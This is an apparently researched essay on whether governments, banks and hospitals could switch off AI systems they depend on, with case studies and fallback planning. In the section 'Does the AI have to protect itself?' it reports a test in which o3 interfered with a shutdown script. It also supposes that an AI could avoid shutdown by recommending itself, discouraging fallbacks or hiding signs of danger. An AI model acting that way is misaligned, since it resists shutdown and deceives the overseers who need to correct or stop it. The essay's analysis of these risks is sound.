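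The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is good evidence that governments will stop one model of an important product when people can use another, but it is less encouraging about how early they will act. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It later helped that each country could ground the MAX in its own airspace without waiting for the FAA. Each government could likewise ban a dangerous AI model, although a national ban would not prevent a disaster that began abroad.

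#### Japan's nuclear reactors

Japan's experience after the Fukushima accident of March 2011 is a closer parallel to stopping a whole technology. The country had 54 reactors, which produced nearly 30 percent of its electricity. Operators shut the surviving reactors for routine inspections and did not restart them, and by May 2012 none was running.

Power companies burned more imported gas, oil and coal, and the government ordered large users in and around Tokyo to cut their peak demand by 15 percent in the first summer. In June 2012 the prime minister, Yoshihiko Noda, said that Japanese society could not survive if all the reactors stayed off. Two of them restarted the next month to prevent shortages around Osaka. But they stopped again in September 2013, and Japan then went without nuclear power for almost two years. Noda had greatly overstated how much Japan needed the reactors, and politicians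 may make the same mistake about AI.

Japan's government put the extra fuel bill from the shutdown at about ¥3.6 trillion in the 2013 financial year, roughly $36 billion. The economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated in 2019 that higher electricity prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 because people heated their homes less, and that this was more than the accident itself killed. By the end of 2024 only 14 reactors had restarted. A society can therefore switch off something very important and still be wrong to do so, or wrong to keep it off for so long.

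Two features of the Japanese case made the shutdown easier than it might be for AI. Japan already had power stations that could burn more fuel, so nobody had to design a substitute in an emergency. Each reactor also had to stop for inspection about every 13 months. After the accident, operators by custom sought local leaders' consent before restarting a reactor, so opponents could keep it off just by withholding consent. An AI model normally keeps running until somebody orders it to stop, so its opponents have to win the argument for a shutdown while its users are already complaining about losing it.

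Both shutdowns also followed visible disasters, whereas the hardest decisions about AI would come before any disaster. Looking only at cases in which people stopped something makes stopping look easier than it is. Governments have been much slower to give up coal and oil, although the harm is well established, because so much of the economy runs on them.

### Can organisations switch off their own AI?

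For Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), 230 people who work in US banking answered questions in April 2026, including "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Of the four answers offered, 37.83 percent chose regulatory reporting of AI failures and 34.35 percent chose "model kill-switch protocols." Together these make up the 72 percent in the headline of Crosman's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026), which suggests that most US banks could not stop a faulty AI model, a stronger claim than the survey supports.

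Seventy-nine people, about a third of the sample, named kill switches as their bank's weakest area. Their banks may still have kill switches, since even a well-prepared bank has a weakest area, and random choice would have given each answer 25 percent. The figures are also shares of individual respondents, not of banks. The publisher, Wolters Kluwer (2026), may have started the misreading that these banks have no kill switches, because its press release said that 34.35 percent of respondents reported that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". The company sells compliance products and advice to banks, so it gains if they feel unprepared.

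Compare the Cloud's *AI Governance and Enterprise Risk* reports on a poll of more than 600 IT and business professionals in Europe by ISACA, an association for IT professionals. In the poll, 59 percent did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 21 percent said it could do so within half an hour. Some of the 59 percent may work for organisations that have a good procedure they've never had to learn. But a procedure that most staff don't know about could be slow to start in an emergency.

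Duffus and May (2026), both Wolters Kluwer employees, argue in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that a bank needs more than a technical switch. It also needs a named person with authority to stop each high-risk model, and agreed conditions that trigger the decision. They write that the switch "exists only on paper" if managers would refuse to use it because essential work would stop too. Dependence can create this problem within a single company, even if the bank owns the model and can turn it off in seconds.

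Banks often do not control the models they use. Duffus and May point out that the vendor may hold the power to take a system offline, while the bank has to answer to regulators, and that older software contracts usually do not give the bank that power. A bank can generally stop sending its own requests to a model, but it can't make the supplier repair the model or withdraw it from other customers. US regulators have left much of this to the banks. Their guidance on model risk, revised in April 2026, excludes generative AI and AI agents.

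#### What Montana's law requires

As introduced in January 2025, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required operators of critical infrastructure controlled "in whole or in part" by AI to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Because people are willing to switch an AI off when they have a fallback, it also matters that operators would have had to test, and review every year, a plan to keep the facility running without AI.

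Montana legislators removed these duties before the governor signed the act on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The act as passed requires only that the operator write a reasonable "risk management policy" after it starts using the system. The operator must consider a recognised standard for managing AI risk, and a plan written under federal requirements is enough. The act does not require a shutdown capability, a fallback or a test. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the bill under a title that refers to "requiring shutdowns", which could easily mislead readers.

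Even this duty covers only an AI system that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, and the act does not define that phrase. It excludes anti-fraud and cybersecurity tools, systems that do narrow procedural tasks, and many chatbots.

The act may also make it harder for the state to order a shutdown. It lets state and local government restrict the lawful use of privately owned computing only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as an example of such an interest. Legislators replaced that example with one about ensuring that a facility has a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could still accept an emergency shutdown, and a power company remains free to turn off its own AI. But a state official who ordered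 a shutdown would have to be ready to defend it in court while the company's customers might be opposing it too.

### Would people still have the power to decide?

The calculations so far assume a government that wants to protect people and has the power to act. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that both the will and the power could weaken as AI replaces human work. They note that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can strike, refuse orders or vote a government out.

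If AI does most of the work, companies and states will need people less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which can give their citizens less attention because they do not rely on taxing them. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies' profits would have a similar reason to listen to those companies. The changes would reinforce one another, as companies used their new wealth to influence politics and culture. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

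People would rely more on AI while institutions relied less on people, so those who wanted a shutdown would have more to lose from it and less power to bring it about. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that limit AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value people give up by following a rule, "the greater the incentive to circumvent" it. If only one country gave up the economic benefits, it could also lose ground to others. The researchers still think intervention is possible, and propose measuring how much influence people have lost, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue.

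The main reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online. It accepts that people could lose their wages, but argues that some would still own the companies and machines, so power would more likely end up with a few people than with nobody. Those few could ask honest AI advisers where events were leading and would have strong reasons to stop before they lost control themselves. On this view, everyone loses power only if AI systems fail to serve the people they are supposed to serve. The notes put the chance of everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI at roughly a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

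This argument is persuasive about who would end up in control, but less reassuring about whether a dangerous system would be switched off. The few owners who kept their power might have the most to lose from a shutdown, while the harm from the system might fall mainly on others.

Another argument in the notes is that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have better AI to help them. That works if responding does not become more expensive in the meantime. Suppose the estimated probability of a $10 trillion disaster rises from 1 to 3 percent over ten years, while growing dependence raises the cost of a shutdown from $100 billion to $400 billion. The probability needed to justify a shutdown then rises from 1 to 4 percent, so the case for one becomes weaker even though the estimated probability of disaster has tripled.

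Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in accounts of this kind each change strengthens the next and society slides towards catastrophe without resisting. Jedlička expects people to organise against AI, perhaps before the most powerful systems arrive, and argues that such conflict could slow or reverse its spread. Japan's experience supports this view, since public opposition helped keep nuclear reactors off for years at great expense. But the Japanese could still vote, protest and withhold consent. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such methods will stop being effective, and the Japanese case cannot show whether they will.

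In a comment on Kulveit (2025), Matthew Barnett suggested that gradual, peaceful human disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. He noted that the aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. The comparison is less comforting if the new system turns out to be dangerous, because people who have given up the power to correct a mistake cannot get it back just by changing their minds.

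### Does the AI have to protect itself?

These arguments all hold even if the AI system has no desire to survive. If forty banks could not process payments without a fraud model, the model would be hard to switch off even if it had no goals of its own, because the banks and their customers would oppose the shutdown. Kulveit and colleagues likewise write that human influence could decline without "a deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems", as companies, governments and individuals each follow their own incentives.

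An AI system that did resist shutdown would make the problem worse. In a 2025 test by Palisade Research, a non-profit group, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs in which it was told to allow the shutdown. The test used simple mathematics problems on an isolated computer, so it is weak evidence about whether a model could resist a determined operator. But if people already depended on a system with that tendency, it could avoid shutdown without overpowering its operators. It could recommend itself for more work, advise managers that a manual fallback was a waste of money, or hide signs of danger until people relied on it too heavily to switch it off. Managers might well accept the advice, since an honest adviser concerned only with next year's budget could give it too.

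## How can essential services keep running without their AI supplier?

A tested fallback helps whether a supplier goes bankrupt, loses a data centre or has to withdraw a dangerous model. Most of the preparation is ordinary work on staffing, data and contracts, and it is easiest to understand through the example of a single hospital department.

### One hospital loses its image-reading supplier

Suppose a hospital takes 400 X-rays and scans a day. An outside supplier's AI marks anything suspicious, moves urgent cases up the queue and drafts reports. Without it, the radiologists could read only 300 a day. The supplier is running out of money. One night it installs a cheaper version of its model that misses more fractures, and two days later its service stops. Two weeks later, a new owner restarts the service.

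A hospital would notice at once if its AI tool shut down, because no results would come back. A faulty update is much harder to spot. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI tool in a Taipei emergency department where 2.8 percent of cases had rib fractures. The tool found 74.5 percent of them. At those rates, 400 images would include about 11 fractures, and the AI would catch about eight. If an update cut its detection rate to 60 percent, it would catch about seven, and nobody would notice the one missing alert.

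The hospital therefore runs 200 old images of known fractures through the AI every night. The same fault would cut the number of fractures it finds from about 149 to 120, and a change in patients could not explain the drop because the images are always the same. This test would not reveal problems caused by a new scanner or a different mix of patients, so radiologists also compare the AI's results with their own reports. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends continuous monitoring with thresholds set in advance.

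When the nightly test fails, the radiologist in charge turns off the AI's marks on the viewing screens. But if the update arrived just after the previous test, as many as 400 images have already gone through the faulty version. Radiologists have to recheck any they passed quickly because the AI found nothing. They can identify those images only if the hospital recorded which version handled each one.

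Losing the AI's ordering of the queue could do more harm than losing its marks on the images. In Taipei, the AI took a median of 10.6 seconds per image, while radiologists' reports took 3.3 hours, including overnight waits. The hospital falls back on a written rule that puts suspected strokes, serious injuries and patients with breathing trouble first. Some urgent patients will not fit the rule, but a radiologist can catch a few of them by glancing through the whole queue every hour.

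The hospital could then switch to a second model, but only if it has already tested that model on its own machines. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that an AI flagged nearly a third fewer breast scans when each maker's machines had a separate threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers had to reset the threshold of Google's breast-screening AI when they ran it at 12 British sites. A second model left on its factory settings could give radiologists too many false alarms or miss disease.

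Hospitals also reorganise care around what a particular tool can do. Participants in the study *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* gave the example of scan results that used to take weeks and now arrive within seconds, while the patient is still in the room. A slower substitute would disrupt appointments as well as the reading of scans.

If a breast-screening programme loses its AI tool and has no second model, the work goes back to radiologists. In simulations for *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, replacing one of two readers with AI cut the reading volume by about half, so losing the tool would roughly double what radiologists have to read. The programme could not easily hire more of them. *Navigating the Spectrum* cites a census that found a 30 percent shortfall of consultant radiologists in 2023 and forecast a 40 percent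 shortfall by 2028.

With overtime, the hospital's radiologists read 340 images a day instead of 300. Since 400 arrive each day, 60 go unread, and the backlog reaches 840 after two weeks. When the AI returns, the department can again read 400 a day, which only keeps up with new images, so it needs more overtime to clear the backlog. At 440 a day, that would take three weeks. If a mediocre second model had let the radiologists read 360 images a day before overtime, the same overtime would have prevented any backlog.

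Staff also need to repair records after an outage. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* (Siochi, Balter and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's network that lost its connections after a cyberattack in 2020. Radiologists viewed images at the scanner, wrote reports on paper and stored images on discs. Afterwards, staff had to send the images to the archive manually and dictate the reports again.

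Finally, the hospital has to treat the restored service as a new product, because the new owner may have changed the model. The hospital repeats its original tests and runs the AI in the background for several days before anyone relies on it. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* describes a radiotherapy department that tested its restored planning system and then used it to recheck treatment plans staff had made on a temporary system.

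| Step | Staff | Data | Contract | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone to check the test every day | Old images with confirmed diagnoses | Notice of every model change | A few minutes of computing |
| Stop | A radiologist on each shift with authority to turn the AI off | Log of which version handled each image | Right to suspend use without penalty | Time to reread up to a day's images |
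| Rank | Emergency doctors and a radiologist to watch the queue | Reason for each referral | None | One radiologist free from routine reading |
| Switch | Engineers, and radiologists who have used the second model | Tested settings for each scanner | Standby service with reserved capacity | Computing for 400 images a day, or readers for 100 more |
| Clear the backlog | Radiologists and clerks | List of everything read during the outage | Overtime terms, or an outside reading company | At least 40 images a day above normal |
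| Return | Engineers and a senior radiologist | The original test images | Supplier's duty to disclose changes | Both systems running for several days |

### Real switchovers

Several hospitals have had to switch systems after cyberattacks or breakdowns, though the systems they lost were not AI. In October 2020 an attack cut the University of Vermont Medical Center off from its patient records and image archive. Within two weeks radiotherapy staff were treating patients on a temporary system, but normal image viewing took 40 days to return. The attack cost an estimated $40 million to $50 million, according to Siochi and colleagues.

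Recovery depended heavily on where the data were. Yale New Haven Health kept its radiotherapy plans in a supplier's cloud, and when the supplier cut off access after a breach, the usual treatment of more than 200 cancer patients stopped for over a week. Staff treated the patients most at risk from a delay by running treatment machines offline, or sent them to another hospital. The Provision Center for Proton Therapy lost its systems on a Monday and Tuesday but was treating 40 patients a day by Friday, because its treatment machines held their own copies of current patients' plans. In an attack on Ireland's public health service, staff could not tell who was having radiotherapy or how many sessions each patient had completed. The attack interrupted treatment for 513 people, according to *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy*.

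Staff can make up for some lost equipment by working longer hours. When a proton therapy system broke down on a Friday in August, staff spent Sunday preparing new treatment plans for other machines, and extended one machine's day from 12 hours to 19. *Management of a Multi-Room Downtime Event in a Multi-System Environment* reports that the broken system was working again late on Wednesday. Staff probably could not have kept up those hours for months.

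The Taipei hospital lost its AI for 14 days when a graphics processor failed. The outage barely tested the fallback, because the researchers had hidden the AI's results from doctors and care never depended on them. *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* offers a more useful example, in which a hospital turned its AI on and off on alternate days. The researchers wanted to measure the tool's effect, but the schedule also kept doctors in practice without it.

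US securities firms and exchanges jointly test their backup sites every autumn. The test checks connections, so a firm could pass it even if both of its sites relied on the same AI supplier. The Pentagon actually changed suppliers when it replaced Claude, but this took months and had not been planned as a test.

In June 2017 the NotPetya malware destroyed most of the shipping company Maersk's computers. Its chairman later said that staff working by hand had kept the fall in volumes to 20 percent while engineers rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Maersk was also lucky. The backup copies of the directory that controls its network were all connected to one another, and the malware wiped every copy except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline.

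### Fallback methods and what defeats them

A second supplier protects a service if the first goes bankrupt, withdraws its model or has an outage in its own systems. The service must pay a standby fee and complete a second round of checks. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026), written by an employee of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, lists security assessment, due diligence, data agreements and access controls among the things a bank must complete before it can test a new supplier's model on internal data. A bank could not do all that on the morning of an outage. A second model in the same cloud does not protect against a cloud outage, and a standby contract without reserved capacity may fail when the first supplier's other customers switch too.

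An open-weight model on the organisation's own computers keeps working if the supplier closes, the internet connection fails or a government bans the supplier's service. The organisation has to buy chips and employ people who can run them, and it may have to accept weaker results. The main risk is then that its own equipment fails. The children's fracture tool ran inside the hospital without the cloud, and was still unavailable on about 16 study days because of failed hard drives, accidental server shutdowns and firewall problems.

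Simpler software, such as a program that applies fixed fraud rules or reuses last week's delivery routes, is one of the few fallbacks that still work when all advanced models share a flaw. It is cheap to run, but someone has to keep it up to date. Companies often lose this fallback by scrapping the old system to save money. In one of Shelby's invented examples, a bank replaces its rules for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model and deletes the rules, which leaves a critical service with no fallback.

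Manual work covers the widest range of failures but costs the most, because staff must be paid and kept in practice. It fails when volumes are large or skilled staff have left. Shelby calls a manual fallback "fictional" if the organisation has let the old process lapse. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, recalls that US states had to call back retired programmers at the start of the pandemic because their unemployment-benefit systems ran on COBOL, which few younger programmers had learned. Price proposes training and skill-retention programmes for essential occupations, as a kind of reserve force. However, people may not spend years learning a job that they expect AI to take, even if that expectation is wrong.

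Portable data and prompts make every other fallback faster. The organisation keeps its records, prompts, test cases and settings in formats that another supplier can use, and builds its applications so that engineers can change the underlying model. This takes some engineering time and means giving up features that only one supplier offers. Suppliers can also obstruct it. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* reports that some restrict access to imaging results. Backups can also be unusable after a cyberattack. *Enhancing cyberattack resiliency through the radiotherapy backup and recovery dashboard tool* warns that ransomware can infect backups of whole applications, and security staff may then have to quarantine those backups.

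An exit contract covers a planned departure, for example after a price rise or the end of a product. It can require months of notice, continued service during the move and the return of the customer's data. These terms can mean a higher price or harder negotiations, and small customers may not get them at all. The contract can also fail if the supplier goes bankrupt, because a supplier with no money and no engineers cannot provide six more months of service. Some customers ask a third party to hold a copy of the model, but the copy is little use without the chips and people to run it.

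Regular drills reveal the mistakes in all these plans, but the drills take up staff time and slow the service for a few hours. An easy drill shows little. A hospital that always practises on a quiet Sunday with its best engineers present does not learn what would happen on a busy Monday morning in winter.

### Choosing a substitute by its scores

A bank that wants a fallback for its language model has hundreds of candidates. Hudson narrows them down using 452 public benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, which he sorts by type of work and then by area of banking. On each benchmark, every pair of models plays a match, and the one with the higher score wins. The ratings work much as they do in chess. Every model starts at 1,500, and the expected result for model i against model j is

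E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri) ÷ 400)),

where R is a model's rating. After the match, the model's rating changes by 32 × w × (S − E). S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and is highest for benchmarks that still separate the best models and that many recent models have taken. If two equally rated models meet on a benchmark with a weight of 0.5, the winner gains 32 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 8 points and the loser drops 8.

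After 20 rounds, Hudson rescales the ratings to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The bank then compares its current model with the best one from a different provider. If its current model scores 68 for compliance work and the best rival scores 66, it would lose 2 points by switching. If the best rival scores 58, it would lose 10 points, or one standard deviation, and should plan for a noticeably worse service.

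The bank cannot use the gap to predict how many more mistakes to expect, because a model that wins by 0.1 percentage points gets the same credit as one that wins by 20. Many scores also come from the developers, and there are few public tests of compliance work. Hudson uses the scores only to draw up a shortlist. To estimate the real loss, the bank can run both models on 1,000 past cases with known answers. If its main model gets 950 right, the substitute gets 920, and the bank handles 5,000 such cases a day, it should expect about 150 more errors a day and needs enough staff to catch them.

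The bank should also count the cases that both models get wrong, because accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. It should check where the substitute runs, since the best-scoring rival may be in the same cloud as the current model.

### Acting before change becomes too costly

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December, that operators of critical infrastructure need to act now. They expect AI to displace workers as it becomes essential to running power grids, transport and communications, which would leave fewer people able to step in or reverse course. Once operators have built AI into these systems, fixing problems could become "prohibitively costly". *Load-Bearing* argues that utilities made a similar mistake in the 1990s when they began connecting their systems to the internet, and that they have struggled with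 cyberattacks ever since.

Pendleton and colleagues want federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies to treat AI in critical infrastructure like other new technology and apply established practices for reducing its risks. They think AI investment has enough momentum to bear the cost. They also point out that AI needs power, water and telecommunications, so AI and infrastructure depend on each other. If a grid operator's AI tools run in data centres that the grid supplies, a long power cut could disable the tools just when the operator needs them to restore power.

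Before it signs a contract with an AI supplier, a hospital can ask for notice of model changes and the return of its data. Once it has reorganised its wards around the supplier's tool, it has much less bargaining power.

Early spending can also be wasted, because many AI tools never become essential. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* describes a government hospital in Southeast Asia that launched a chatbot in December 2023 and discontinued it in February 2025, after low use. A tested backup chatbot would have been a poor investment. It therefore makes sense to arrange inexpensive protections, such as exit terms and portable data, at the start, and to pay for spare capacity only when the organisation is about to become dependent on the tool. The best time to check for that dependence is before managers cut the jobs or close the old system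 that the fallback needs.

### Which functions justify the expense?

Suppose a second image-reading model costs a hospital £200,000 a year. If the hospital expects one long outage every ten years, the second model has to prevent £2 million of harm in that outage to pay for itself. It might do so for emergency scans, where a delay can kill or disable someone, but a backup at the same price for a tool that types up notes almost certainly would not.

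Refusing AI to avoid dependence can do more harm than an occasional outage. In the study of Google's breast-screening AI, which used 115,973 past mammograms, detection rose from 7.54 to 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women. At face value, a programme that screened 100,000 women without the AI would miss about 180 cancers it could have found with it. The true loss is probably smaller, since later screening would catch some of them and others might never have caused harm. But that loss would recur every year, whereas a long outage might never happen.

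Drills do the same harm on a smaller scale. Turning the AI off one day in 20 would mean missing about nine of those 180 cancers. The hospital could avoid most of this loss by hiding the AI's marks until the radiologist has recorded an opinion. That keeps radiologists in practice, but it does not test whether there are enough of them to work without the AI.

Shelby recommends sorting AI tools by how critical they are and how easily the organisation could manage without them. Critical tools with no fallback need the most money and the board's attention. Critical tools with a fallback need regular rehearsals. The rest need little beyond a check that they have not gradually taken on critical work. A tool can also become more critical without any change to the technology, as a bank's customer-service chatbot does if the bank shrinks its call centre.

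The choice of fallback should depend on how quickly an outage would cause harm. Emergency scans, ambulance dispatch and card fraud checks justify a fallback that is always ready, because people could be harmed or lose money within hours. An automated warehouse that supplies hospitals could keep a few days' stock of vital medicines where staff can reach it by hand. For claims processing, where harm builds slowly, a small hospital may be better off arranging a line of credit than paying for a second system. For note-taking, coding and most office work, exit terms and portable data are probably enough.

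Some organisations cannot afford the fallbacks they need. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji et al., 2024), a report on a workshop with infrastructure operators and officials, suggests that organisations share staff in emergencies. This works well when one hospital is in trouble, but in the Irish cyberattack all five public radiotherapy departments stopped at once, and only private clinics still had working systems. A small hospital should therefore look for a partner that uses a different supplier.
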